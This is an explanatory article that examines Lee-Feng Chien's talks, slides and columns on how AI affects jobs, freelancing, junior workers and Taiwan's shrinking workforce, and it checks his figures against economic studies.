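# Lee-Feng Chien on AI's effects on jobs, work and everyday life

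## Who Lee-Feng Chien is and how he thinks AI changes the value of work

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰, surname 簡) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who ran Google's Taiwan office from 2006 to 2020 and now speaks widely about artificial intelligence and work. He earned his doctorate at National Taiwan University in 1991 with research on Chinese language models. A language model is a statistical program that predicts which words come next. After "the weather today is very", for example, it should rank "good" and "bad" far above other words. ChatGPT runs on a much larger model of the same kind. According to the speaker's biography in AI Academy's *AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices* (2025), Chien was a research fellow at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, from 1993 to 2006, and then became Google Taiwan's first managing director.

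Since 2020 Chien has worked mostly with start-ups. As of September 2025 he sat on the boards of iKala and Appier, which has listed in Japan, and had co-founded an angel fund. Both companies sell AI to businesses, so he has a commercial interest in businesses adopting it. He also advises the government. 中央社's *Google台灣區前總經理簡立峰受邀中醫大演講「AI賦能與未來人才」* (2026), a press release about one of his talks, lists him as an adviser to the economic development committee of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet.

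His views on work come from a scattered set of interviews, talks, slides and columns:

- **28 December 2022.** Four weeks after ChatGPT's release, Chien told the trade paper DIGITIMES that it was a "firepower display" by its maker, OpenAI, and not yet a product, as Lin and Wu report in *Lee-Feng Chien, former Google Taiwan director*.
- **Autumn 2023.** He gave a long interview to a media-literacy programme on Taiwan's National Education Radio. The full transcript, 新聞真假掰's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代!未來80分才及格,教育要小心「大腦外包」?* (2023), carries the date 3 October.
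- **9 April 2024.** He spoke at Tamkang University. The student paper covered the talk on 7 May in TKU Times' *Dr. Lee-Feng Chien* (2024).
- **Spring 2025.** He returned to the radio programme. 紀 and 張, in *1%使用者擁99%資源?*, summarise the conversation without dating it, but it turns on the chipmaker TSMC's extra US$100 billion investment in America and a tariff dispute still unsettled, which points to that spring.
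- **January 2026.** The slides for a lecture on companies and future talent survive as 簡's *企業AI賦能與未來人才* (2026).
- **24 and 25 June 2026.** He spoke at a business fair in Taipei, which 傅 (2026) covered in *簡立峰：哆啦A夢在路上，快來了！*, and the next day at China Medical University.
- **17 October 2026.** He published a column on talent in the magazine 數位時代 (Business Next), 簡's *AI人才缺口在哪？* (2026).
- **19 November 2026.** He addressed founders at the Meet Taipei start-up fair. 郭 (2026), in *AI創業為何有人成功、有人失敗？*, reported the talk, and the magazine's podcast notes, 數位時代's *EP 323. AI時代矽谷流行一人創業，但台灣適合團隊打拚，為什麼？* (2026), confirm the day.

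Only the 2023 transcript shows his reasoning step by step. The slides are headings and pictures, and most of the other sources are summaries written by other people.

### Chatbots, agents and exposed jobs

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or other content. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An exposed job contains tasks that AI can do or speed up, but the job may change without disappearing. Chien made this distinction in 2023, when he said that the 300 million office workers in a much-quoted forecast would feel AI's effects but would not necessarily lose their jobs to it.

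His view of the technology has changed considerably since then. In the 2023 interview, he said that ChatGPT could neither reason nor plan. He guessed that language models might cover a tenth of human abilities and assumed that machines would not manage the rest in his lifetime. In the January 2026 slides, he presents agents as practical because of better reasoning and planning, and he lists shopping, filling in forms, keeping records, scheduling and auditing as work for them. The first of his two general claims about the value of work therefore dates from the chatbot period, and the second mostly from the agent period.

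### The 80-point pass mark

Taiwanese students traditionally pass at 60 out of 100, and graduate students at 70. Chien told 新聞真假掰 that AI raises the passing mark to 80. He argues that someone who drafts with AI might save 30% of the working day, but everyone else has the same tool, so the people who receive the work come to expect more and the value of the person doing it gradually falls. A professional now has to beat the computer's 80, and needs about 90 for the difference to be noticeable, because hardly anyone can tell 81 from 80.

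In a hypothetical office, ten people write product descriptions. Nine of them produce work that scores 60 points, while the tenth, Mei, reliably reaches 70, so clients ask for her and she earns more. The office then buys a writing tool that brings anyone's draft up to 80. This improves Mei's work by ten points and her colleagues' by twenty, which erases her lead. Clients who used to be pleased with a 70 now send it back. Nobody has lost a job and every description is better, but Mei can no longer charge extra for hers.

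This works only if clients pay for the difference between workers and the tool lifts everyone to the same level. Chien accepts the first condition, writing in his October 2026 column that people are less and less willing to pay for anything undifferentiated. He gave two versions of the second in the same interview. In offices, he said, the computer supplied the 80, but for homework, typing the teacher's question into ChatGPT earned only 60. A pupil might reach 80 by working with the system until it gave a better answer than classmates had found, and 90 by pursuing a subject they liked. The short written account of the interview, 吳 and 張's *AI讓我們八十分才算及格!如何面對真正「電腦」時代?*, keeps the 80 but leaves out the homework example. The omission matters because the two versions have different consequences. In the office version, a worker gets the good result by owning the tool. In the homework version, skill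 with the tool already separates people, so the second condition is only partly met.

The marks are a teacher's shorthand, and Chien offers no measurements to support them. There is also no reason to expect AI's score to stay the same. Where AI now produces work worth 90, his argument still applies but the threshold is higher, so his advice to aim for 90 no longer helps.

### The 1:99 gap

At Tamkang in 2024, Chien said that AI might not replace jobs, but "those who use AI will replace those who do not". He put ChatGPT use in Taiwan at only 25%. In 2025, he told the radio programme that AI lets 1% of people hold 99% of the opportunity and ability.

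His example was a report on US tariffs. A skilled user gives the job to several AI systems, makes them compete, and keeps the best result. The user also has AI judge whether the contents are true, and switches between systems during the work. According to 紀 and 張, he added that the user's decisions improve along with the document, and that this widens the gap between that user and everyone else. He also told listeners to train AI the way a Pokémon trainer would. The method can expose errors, because if two systems give different tariff rates for the same product, at least one is wrong and the user knows what to check. It fails when both systems make the same mistake, so someone still has to check the tariff schedule.

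The ratio is another matter. On the January 2026 slides Chien extends it to firms and countries, and there he writes it as a question. A caption mentioning AI training for the cabinet in 2024 suggests that he may have been using the idea before the radio interview. The material around it is thin:

- One slide on "1%" talent rests on a headline about a Google engineer who said that the coding agent Claude Code built in an hour what her team had spent a year on. That is one person's experience with one project.
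- Another lists feats of the top 1%, such as halving the time needed to discover a drug and cutting a building's design from two weeks to six hours. The credit line reads "Answer by Gemini", Google's own AI model, and 簡 gives no other source.
- A third sets the stock-market value of seven large companies, US$21 trillion, above China's economy at US$19 trillion. Market value is what investors would pay for a company's whole future, and GDP is what a country produces in one year, so the comparison cannot show that the companies command more resources.

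His figures for agents are no firmer. In June 2026, as 傅 reported, he described single workers in Taiwan who do the work of ten or a hundred people, and some in Silicon Valley who do the work of a thousand. He also said a team of three with enough computing power might do the work of 300,000, though at a thousand each they would do the work of only 3,000. The safest reading is that all these figures mean "a great deal more".

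### Does AI narrow the differences between workers or widen them?

AI brought everyone in Mei's office to the same level, but in the tariff example it lets a few people get far ahead of the rest. Field studies have found both patterns, though in different kinds of work.

The narrowing shows up clearly in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers received the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Issues resolved per hour rose by 15% on average. Less skilled workers gained about 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work slipped a little. This is close to what happened to Mei, and it supports Chien's claim that the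 best workers' lead shrinks. But the study measured output, not pay, so whether those workers then earn less is still a guess.

Among small businesses in Kenya, by contrast, an AI adviser widened the gap between strong and weak performers. Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could consult over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. Over five months the adviser made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly fell back by about 8%. Chien would expect the gap to widen, though the difference was far smaller than 99 to 1.

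The difference probably comes from the kind of task. A support question usually has a known good answer, and software can pass the habits of the best staff on to everyone else. Running a shop is more open-ended, so an adviser will produce a dozen plausible suggestions and the owner has to know which ones to ignore. Most office jobs include both kinds of work, but the 80-point pass mark should hold best for short, well-defined tasks, and the widening gap should appear mostly in tasks where the hard part is choosing what to do.

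Neither study tested agents, which could make both claims true in a second way, by increasing how much one person produces. Suppose one of Mei's colleagues, Jun, sets up agents to write all ten people's descriptions and spends the day checking them against the products. Each description is still worth 80, so quality is as even as before, but Jun's output is ten times anyone else's, and the office may decide it needs only Jun. But if Jun has to read every line carefully, reading time limits that output, and a ratio of one to a thousand is hard to believe for any work where mistakes are serious.

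Chien's ratio also treats ability and opportunity as the same thing, though they can differ. If a client hires only the best bidder, someone who scores 91 gets the whole contract and someone who scores 90 gets nothing, although they are nearly equal in skill. Chien described something similar in June 2026, when he said that AI would hit the professions hard, while those who remained in them would serve more clients and earn more.

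His most recent statements suggest that the advantage in the tariff example may not last. In the October 2026 column, 簡 calls learning tools quickly a strong competitive asset for now, but expects it to stand out much less in three to five years. He roughly estimates that 20 people in 100 learn well, while only one or two in several thousand are truly creative. In November he told founders that when all competitors can get similar AI tools, the barrier that protects a business is 80% knowledge of the field and 20% skill with AI. 郭 reports no data behind that split, and the 80 is unrelated to the pass mark. But if he is even roughly right, every analyst will soon set several AIs to compete on one report. Doing so will be part of the pass mark, and the better report on US tariffs will come from the analyst who already knew how customs offices classify goods.

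## Judging which jobs AI will change or replace

In 2023 Chien told radio listeners that AI would affect 300 million office workers without necessarily replacing them. His figure almost certainly came from the bank Goldman Sachs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a report of 26 March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They started from an American database that describes more than 900 occupations by their tasks. They judged that AI could do 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity, up to a moderate level of difficulty, and calculated the share of each occupation's workload that those 13 make up. Then they extended the results to the rest of the world.

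The 300 million figure measures an amount of work in full-time job equivalents. Four clerks who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one job, though AI affects all four and may replace none of them. The number of people who would notice a change is therefore much larger than 300 million. The economists also counted work outside offices, but most of the exposed work is in offices because they assumed that AI could not automate outdoor or physical jobs.

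The economists also roughly estimated that AI would replace 7% of US employment, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. This split supports Chien's distinction, but it depends on a cut-off they chose for illustration, which counts a job as replaced if AI could do at least half of its work. In most exposed occupations, AI could do between a quarter and half of the work, so a slightly lower cut-off could move many of them from "assisted" to "replaced".

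### People who use AI can lose work too

Whether learning to use AI is enough to keep a job depends on how much work there is to do. The line TKU Times reported from Tamkang, that people who use AI will replace those who do not, omits this, so a listener could think that learning the tools is enough.

Suppose AI makes everyone in Mei's office of ten 25% more productive. If clients order as many product descriptions as before, eight people can do the work of ten, because 8 × 1.25 = 10. Two people then lose their jobs, even though all ten use AI. If descriptions become cheaper and clients order 25% more, the office needs all ten. In general, the number of staff needed is 10 × (1 + growth in demand) ÷ (1 + growth in productivity), so if demand grows by only 10%, the office needs 8.8 people.

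Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng describes the same two possibilities in *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026). She estimates that over the previous year AI reduced US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month, but added about 9,000 a month in occupations where it mainly assists people. Demand has evidently grown enough to add jobs in some occupations but not in others.

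Freelancers in Bangladesh have seen both sides of this. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), researchers interviewed 30 of them. Twenty-one used generative AI, sixteen said it was replacing human work, and thirteen were in both groups. One designer said that a logo which used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. Three eight-hour days contain 96 quarter-hours, so if that were the whole job, demand for logos would have to grow almost a hundredfold to keep the same number of designers busy. (Talking to the client takes time too, so the real figure is lower.)

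American workers as a whole report a better experience. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) discusses a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. That fits Chien's advice to learn the tools. But the respondents judged the causes themselves, and they would seldom know about jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

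### The freelance figures

One of Chien's January 2026 slides is headed "AI steals 21% of freelance jobs". Chien credits *Harvard Business Review*, which had reported on research by the economists Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024). Their paper, *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analysed about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on one large, unnamed freelance platform. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for and compared writing and coding with data entry, audio and video work, which they expected language models to affect less. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21% more than posts for the comparison jobs.

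The 21% is therefore not a share of all freelance jobs. Suppose a platform has 100 writing posts and 100 data-entry posts a week, and a weak market cuts data entry to 80. If writing drops to 56, it has fallen by 44%, but only the part beyond data entry's fall, which is 30%, counts towards the estimate. Posts in the real comparison group fell as well. The slide's other figures need similar care:

| Slide label | Extra fall in posts | Work it covers | AI tools behind the comparison |
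|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30.37% | Proofreading, ghostwriting, editing | ChatGPT |
| Software | 20.62% | Software, apps and websites | ChatGPT |
| Graphic design and 3D | 17.01% | Graphic design (18.49%) and 3D modelling (15.57%) | Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 |
| Engineering | 10.42% | Mostly electrical engineering that needs coding | ChatGPT |

Below the English figures, Chien adds a line in Chinese about fewer outsourced white-collar vacancies, which is closer to what the economists measured. In that line he puts the loss in programming at "20~30%", but the economists' estimate for software is at the very bottom of that range.

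The effect is much smaller when measured by freelancers' work instead of clients' posts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of writing services in which freelancers had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT appeared. However, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided posts on a leading platform into 116 groups of skills and found that total demand rose after ChatGPT appeared, though only for skills that AI complements or does not affect.

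The newest figures show the same unevenness. OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients pay freelancers to do. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report that posts for content writing fell at more than twice the overall rate between early 2023 and early 2025, while video and animation grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. They sorted Upwork's work into 63 categories. If AI were simply replacing freelancers, work that people often do in ChatGPT would lose share and work they seldom do there would gain it. This happened in 43 of the categories but not in the other 20.

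Chien's label "software" also covers kinds of work that are moving in opposite directions. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, web development's share of Upwork's posts fell by about two percentage points, while mobile development's rose by slightly more. On another slide, Chien describes programmers moving from writing code to editing it, and gives the figure "35%+" without saying what it measures. A web developer in the Bangladeshi interviews works this way. She no longer writes 40% of her code, and edits what ChatGPT produces. Even if Chien's description is right, it doesn't settle the question from Mei's office, because the number of programmers still depends on how much more software people want.

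AI agents can now complete far more freelance work than ChatGPT could in 2023. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real paid projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Declines in freelance work during ChatGPT's first eight months are therefore a poor guide to the effects of today's agents. Still, about six in ten of the best agent's projects would fall below a professional's standard, and someone would have to check the work to identify them.

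AI may affect employees later than freelancers. A client can stop posting small jobs immediately, but a firm that wants fewer staff has to dismiss people or wait for them to leave.

### The 2.5% figure and junior office jobs

Chien says AI affects 2.5% of white-collar work, a figure that looks far more reassuring than his previous one. He says the effect is large on junior jobs in knowledge services and small on manufacturing. The chart beneath lists tax, financial and management analysis, customer service, software, accounting, law and several kinds of assistant.

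The slide's wording does not match its source. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimates that 2.5% of all US employment would be at risk of job loss if firms everywhere adopted the uses AI already has and cut staff in proportion to the time saved. This is an estimate of jobs replaced, but Chien labels it as jobs affected, although he distinguished between the two on the radio. Anyone comparing the slide with the radio interview might think that AI's reach had shrunk from 300 million people to a small minority of office workers. The slide also leaves out the bank's main estimate, that wide adoption of AI would displace 6–7% of American workers, with a range of 3–14% under other assumptions. The bank's economists expect most of the resulting unemployment to be temporary.

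The list of occupations is better supported. The bank's own high-risk group includes programmers, accountants, legal and administrative assistants and customer service staff. On the word "junior", the same article reports that unemployment among workers aged 20 to 30 in exposed technology jobs had risen by almost three percentage points since the start of 2025.

Later payroll data support this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) breaks down that figure: since November 2022, employment at that age had fallen 11% in the most exposed occupations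 and grown 10% in the least exposed. If each group began with 100 jobs, one now has 89 and the other 110. That is a gap of 19%, and about half of it comes from growth in the least exposed occupations.

These are differences between groups, and AI may not have caused all of them. 冷眸 (2026) points out in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* that the gap shrinks once the researchers allow for education, and that part of the divergence began before generative AI was common. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026 and found none, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both results can be right if graduates who would once have become junior programmers are finding other work.

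European evidence suggests that AI affects hiring first. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as other firms.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ruled out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, though employers were already reorganising tasks. Researchers disagree about whether AI hurts junior workers more than senior ones. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites data from 110 economies showing that job advertisements fell for occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

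If the American gap does reflect AI, it is hard to reconcile with the line from Tamkang. That line implies that people in their early twenties, who are often said to be the most fluent users of AI, should be replacing older workers. Instead, they are losing ground in occupations exposed to AI, where work experience seems to matter more than skill with the tools.

### The case that entry-level jobs will survive

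The human-resources analyst Josh Bersin thinks predictions that entry-level jobs will disappear are nonsense. In *No, Entry Level Jobs Are Not Going Away*, he argues that firms hire beginners partly to have experienced staff later, and that beginners also cost less and are quick to show older colleagues how to use AI. Almost every personnel chief and head of recruiting at his 2025 conference told him they were rebuilding their programmes for young employees, because earlier cuts had left them short of people to promote.

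Some large employers have since acted on that reasoning. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-level Jobs* (2026) names IBM, Dropbox and Cloudflare among firms planning to hire more beginners. It also cites a survey of 850 business leaders in seven countries, 39% of whom had already reduced or cut entry-level roles because of AI.

Bersin is right that an economy needs beginners, but a single firm can do without them for years if it hires people its competitors trained. American job advertisements in May 2026 fit this pattern, with entry-level posts down 7.5% from a year earlier and senior posts up 14.7%, according to *The Capability Transfer*. Entry-level jobs will probably survive in smaller numbers, and employers will expect more of the people who get them.

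### Physical work, human contact and robots

Two of Chien's slides rank jobs that need physical labour or human contact as the least affected, and link to a report by the consultancy McKinsey. Their labels seem to match a chart in *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), which divides each occupation's hours into physical and non-physical work and marks how much of it needs social skills. The chart describes what people do at work but does not measure AI's effect on them.

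Other figures in the McKinsey report do support the ranking. Yee and colleagues estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, which they stress is not a forecast of job losses. Non-physical work takes up 65% of all hours, and software could automate about two-thirds of it (44% of all hours). Physical work takes up the other 35%, and robots could automate a little over a third of it (13% of all hours). Human contact also offers some protection, since McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* puts leadership, coaching and negotiation among the less exposed skills.

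But "physical" covers very different jobs. Yee and colleagues include nurses and firefighters in the group they expect to remain mostly human. Drivers, shelf stockers and machine operators are in a group that machines could in theory take over almost completely. The 2023 Goldman Sachs report rated construction and maintenance as barely exposed, but its economists had assumed that AI could not do physical work. When they dropped that assumption, their estimate of the exposed share of American work rose from 25% to 35%.

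The counterexample is in Chien's own slides, which present "AI drivers" and "AI porters" as new colleagues and report that Waymo's driverless taxis went from 150,000 to 250,000 paid rides a week. By November 2026 they were giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If a full-time driver carries 100 fares a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers. That is a small number nationally, but ridership has doubled since Chien's slide. The expansion had a setback in November, when California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country.

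Chien's warehouse example is a humanoid robot that moves boxes at Amazon. Yee and colleagues give reasons to expect slower progress with humanoids. Most run for only two to four hours on a charge, and a safe, advanced one costs US$150,000–500,000, but the price would need to fall to roughly US$20,000–50,000 for wide use.

How serious a mistake would be may be a better guide than either of Chien's two tests. Goldman Sachs considered this in 2025, along with how repetitive the tasks are, and the jobs it rated lowest-risk include air traffic controllers, radiologists and pharmacists. An air traffic controller works at a screen and never meets a passenger, so the job would be at risk under Chien's ranking.

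All these rankings use American jobs, but Taiwan has a larger share of its workers in factories. Job security in physical work there depends heavily on what robots can do. A technician who repairs a different machine in a different building each day is much less likely to lose work to robots than an operator who loads the same machine all day.

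## Bringing AI into a Taiwanese firm

On one of his January 2026 slides, Chien introduces AI as a new colleague and lists four elements of working with it: adjusting workflows, adopting AI services, equipping employees and transforming the company. He doesn't explain them there, but Mei's office shows why a firm needs more than the AI tool itself.

With the writing tool, ten people produce drafts faster than the one editor who approves them can read, so clients wait as long as before. The office could adjust its workflow by letting writers approve each other's routine descriptions, leaving the editor only the difficult ones. To equip its employees, it would teach them to catch the tool's typical mistakes, such as listing a feature the product doesn't have. Transforming the company means changing what it sells; for instance, the office might stop charging per description and instead run its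 clients' whole online catalogues.

### Three pairings of people and agents

On another slide, Chien pairs three office jobs with AI agents and expects people to direct the agents in ordinary conversation. He gives each pairing one line and doesn't discuss what might go wrong.

In customer service, an AI agent checks the company's database while a person deals with the customer. If a hotel guest disputes a cancellation charge, for example, the agent finds the booking and the rule, and the clerk decides whether to give a refund. An answer from the database looks reliable even if the record is out of date or belongs to another guest with the same name. The written rule may also be incomplete. The staff may all know that regulars get an extra day to cancel, even though nobody wrote it down. Chien lists a firm's tacit knowledge among AI's weak points.

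Small error rates also add up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time gets all five right only 77% of the time. In *YC X26 Batch Breakdown*, a review of new start-ups, Chepenko argues that 90% reliability is as bad as failure in high-stakes work, and that nobody will let an agent act there without checks, logs and a way to undo the action. The hotel could let its agent read bookings freely but require a clerk to approve every refund.

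When an AI agent analyses advertising data, the marketing manager still sets the goal and the budget, and has to check whether an advertisement caused the sales that followed it. Suppose 5% of the returning customers who see advertisement A buy something, compared with 2% of the new customers who see advertisement B. The agent will probably choose A. But if 4.5% of the returning customers and 0.5% of the new ones would have bought anyway, A raised the purchase rate by only 0.5 percentage points, while B raised it by 1.5. The manager can find this out by withholding each advertisement from a random group of customers, though this will lose a few sales.

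Recruiters hand over more of their judgement, because their agent both gathers CVs and assesses them. They still have to define the job, interview people and answer for the rejections. Mistakes are harder to notice than at the hotel desk, because a good applicant whom the agent rejects goes elsewhere, whereas a guest who gets the wrong refund complains. If the agent picks 20 CVs out of 500, the recruiter should also read a random 20 of the other 480 to see whether it is missing good people.

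Applicants use AI too, and 韋 (2026) warns them in *用ChatGPT求職，被嫌沒誠意* that a CV written with ChatGPT can seem insincere. Once most CVs are equally polished, the agent has fewer differences to judge them by. The 80-point pass mark therefore makes the combination of AI-written CVs and AI screening less useful to the employer.

### A shrinking workforce

Chien wants Taiwanese firms to adopt AI mainly because the country is short of workers. In 2023, the programme notes for his radio interview with 新聞真假掰 listed AI's boost to the workforce as one of Taiwan's advantages, along with its AI chip supply chain. In November 2026, as 郭 reported, he told founders that other countries were still discussing whether AI would replace people, while many Taiwanese firms could not find anyone to hire. He sees a business opportunity in using AI to do work that a hotel, shop or clinic has no staff for.

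On 28 August 2026 the National Development Council, the government's planning agency, published population projections up to 2075. Taiwan's population could nearly halve by then, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's population projected to nearly halve by 2075* (2026). The working-age population is projected to fall faster, by 10.62 million or 67%, and from 2037 more than half of it will be 45 or older, as Hong Kong China News Agency's *台生育率下降 學者籲進一步推估勞動力需求* (2026) reports. In 2027 Taiwan will have fewer than 200,000 people aged 18 and, for the first time, more than half a million aged 85 or over, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's population of young people shrinking, 85+ to rise above 500K* (2026).

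A fall of 67% over 50 years is about 2.2% a year. If the same share of working-age people have jobs, output per worker must grow by about 2.2% a year to keep the economy the same size. Fewer people will share that output, though, so output per worker needs to grow by only about 0.9% a year to keep output per resident steady.

Those projections cover the supply of workers. t.media also cites a council projection of a shortage of up to 500,000 workers by 2030, in agriculture and other sectors, which is about 4% of the 11.6 million people who had jobs in 2025. The labour scholar Shin Ping-lung (辛炳隆) told the Hong Kong agency that the government should also project how many workers each industry will need, because industries adopt AI at different speeds. People lose their jobs if an industry's need for workers falls faster than the supply, and the shortage continues if it falls more slowly. Both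 could happen at once, so Taiwan might lack hotel cleaners while its graduates struggle to find junior office jobs.

Taiwan's job figures for 2025 suggest that hiring was harder for blue-collar jobs than for office jobs. Unemployment averaged 3.35%, the lowest since 2001, according to Taiwan's central bank. White-collar employment grew by 35,000, while blue-collar employment fell by 21,000. The bank's figures don't show whether factories and farms wanted fewer workers or couldn't find enough, but with unemployment so low, a shortage of workers is at least plausible.

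All three of Chien's pairings involve office work, so they help only indirectly with a shortage of manual workers. For example, an agent can take a hotel's bookings overnight but can't change the beds. Chien seems to recognise this, since on a slide about whether AI will save Taiwan he lists the arrival of robots after equipping individuals and delaying the shortage.

His other reason, also put as a question, is that competitors may overtake firms that hold back. These competitors may be newcomers. In November he described American entrepreneurs who buy a small company, such as a law firm, and rebuild its work around AI. In *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026*, Hamamoto (2026) found that some start-ups accepted by Y Combinator, an American programme for young companies, go further. One is an insurer with no underwriters. Hamamoto points out that, unlike a company selling AI tools,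 a start-up that provides the service itself doesn't have to persuade existing firms to change how they work. The threat to a Taiwanese firm depends on how much more productive AI makes such rivals.

### How much more productive?

Besides faster drug discovery and six-hour building design, Chien's slide of feats credited to Gemini includes diagnosing rare diseases 1.2 years earlier.

Even if these figures are right, they are hard to interpret. Cutting building design from two weeks to six hours would make it 13 times faster if two weeks means 80 working hours, or 56 times faster if it means 336 hours on the clock. AI might well produce a first sketch in six hours, but a building also needs engineering calculations and permits. Likewise, if discovery takes four of the twelve years a new drug needs, halving it saves two years, or a sixth of the total. In November, Chien again named drug screening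 and building design as promising fields for what he calls "agentic R&D", in which AI takes part in research and development, but 郭 reports no measured gains from it.

The story of the Google engineer is much better documented. On 3 January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted that people there had been trying since the previous year to build a system for coordinating AI agents. She said she gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of the problem, and in an hour it generated what they had built. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts, including one where she calls the result a toy version built on some of the existing ideas.

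According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), which Chien's slide links to, the engineer further clarified the next day that Google had built several versions over the year without a clear winner. She said the version Claude Code built was a useful starting point but not fit for production. Chien's heading, "1 Hour vs 1 Year", leaves this out.

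Dogan explained in posts collected by PPC Land (2026) that the year had gone into comparing designs. She added that Claude Code had chosen the right design without instructions, but she could recognise it as right only because she already knew the field. Another developer rebuilt a three-year project in a couple of hours and said this was possible only because of those three years. A firm can expect similar speed when it rebuilds something its staff understand well, but much less when nobody yet knows what to build.

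Gains across whole jobs are far smaller. In a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer support workers resolved 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant similar to the agent in Chien's customer-service pairing. PPC Land cites a self-reported 20% productivity gain at Norway's sovereign wealth fund, equivalent to 213,000 hours, but saved hours raise output only if staff use them well.

A huge speed-up on one task can produce a modest gain overall. If drawings take up a fifth of an architect's week and AI makes them 13 times faster to produce, the whole week's work takes about 18% less time, so the architect can do about 23% more.

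Taiwan's national statistics can't show whether using AI has made office workers more productive. Employment grew by only 0.26% in 2025, so nearly all economic growth that year counts as higher output per worker. But foreign orders for chips and AI servers would raise output per worker even if no Taiwanese office used AI.

A rival that is 15% or 20% more productive is a serious problem for a firm with thin margins. But the firm has time to respond, which it would not have against a rival that works 50 times faster.

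### Users and designers

By October 2026, Chien thought the main obstacle was people. He writes in his column that Taiwanese firms use AI reasonably well but cannot yet lead or design with it. He compares a firm that only uses AI to someone who buys an air conditioner and installs it very well. That person has a skill but can't sell it or compete on it. He argues that if everyone is only a user, Taiwan will be good at purchasing but create little business of its own.

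The comparison is a little unfair to installers, who do sell their skill. But he is right that competitors can buy the same tool, so a lasting advantage has to come from something the firm builds itself.

However, this matters much less for the labour shortage. A hotel that can't find a night clerk needs an AI agent to answer the phone, whether or not other hotels have one too. Such firms only need to use AI well, while designing it matters for firms that want to sell AI products or win customers from abroad.

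The column contains no data on how many Taiwanese firms design with AI, and one of Chien's examples suggests that the situation is mixed. In November he said that National Taiwan University and its hospital would show more than 100 smart-medicine projects at an upcoming trade fair, and that doctors had developed many of them. The number of projects doesn't show whether they work, but these doctors are designers with the field knowledge that Chien considers most of a business's protection.

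He advises start-ups to look for such knowledge in established companies, which have real problems to solve and years of data. Some also have foreign offices and customers that a start-up could use. He says a new company should value data as highly as its people, and keep its management flat from the first day.

### One-person companies

Chien strongly advises against one-person start-ups in Taiwan, even if AI can do much of the work, because the home market is too small for them to grow quickly. He makes an exception for founders who plan for markets such as the United States or Japan from the first day. In its podcast notes, 數位時代 adds a second reason: Silicon Valley has a full range of professional services to support someone working alone, while in Taiwan only hardware has that kind of support, and hardware needs a team.

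According to the same notes, 19 of the 100 start-ups Y Combinator selected this year are one-person companies. Counts of its 2026 groups give lower figures:

| Group | Companies | Solo founders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026 | 199 | 22 | 11% |
| Spring 2026 | about 205 | 26 | 13% |

The winter count comes from Extruct's *YC W26 Batch Breakdown* and the spring count from Chepenko. A solo founder may also have employees, so the share of true one-person companies is probably even lower. Hamamoto counts 236 companies in the summer group but doesn't separate teams of one from teams of two. About 30% of the summer group would have to be one-person companies for all three groups together to reach 19%. Chien may have meant the autumn group, which was still incomplete in late August.

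Solo founders are also common outside Y Combinator. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) found that the share of new American start-ups with a solo founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025.

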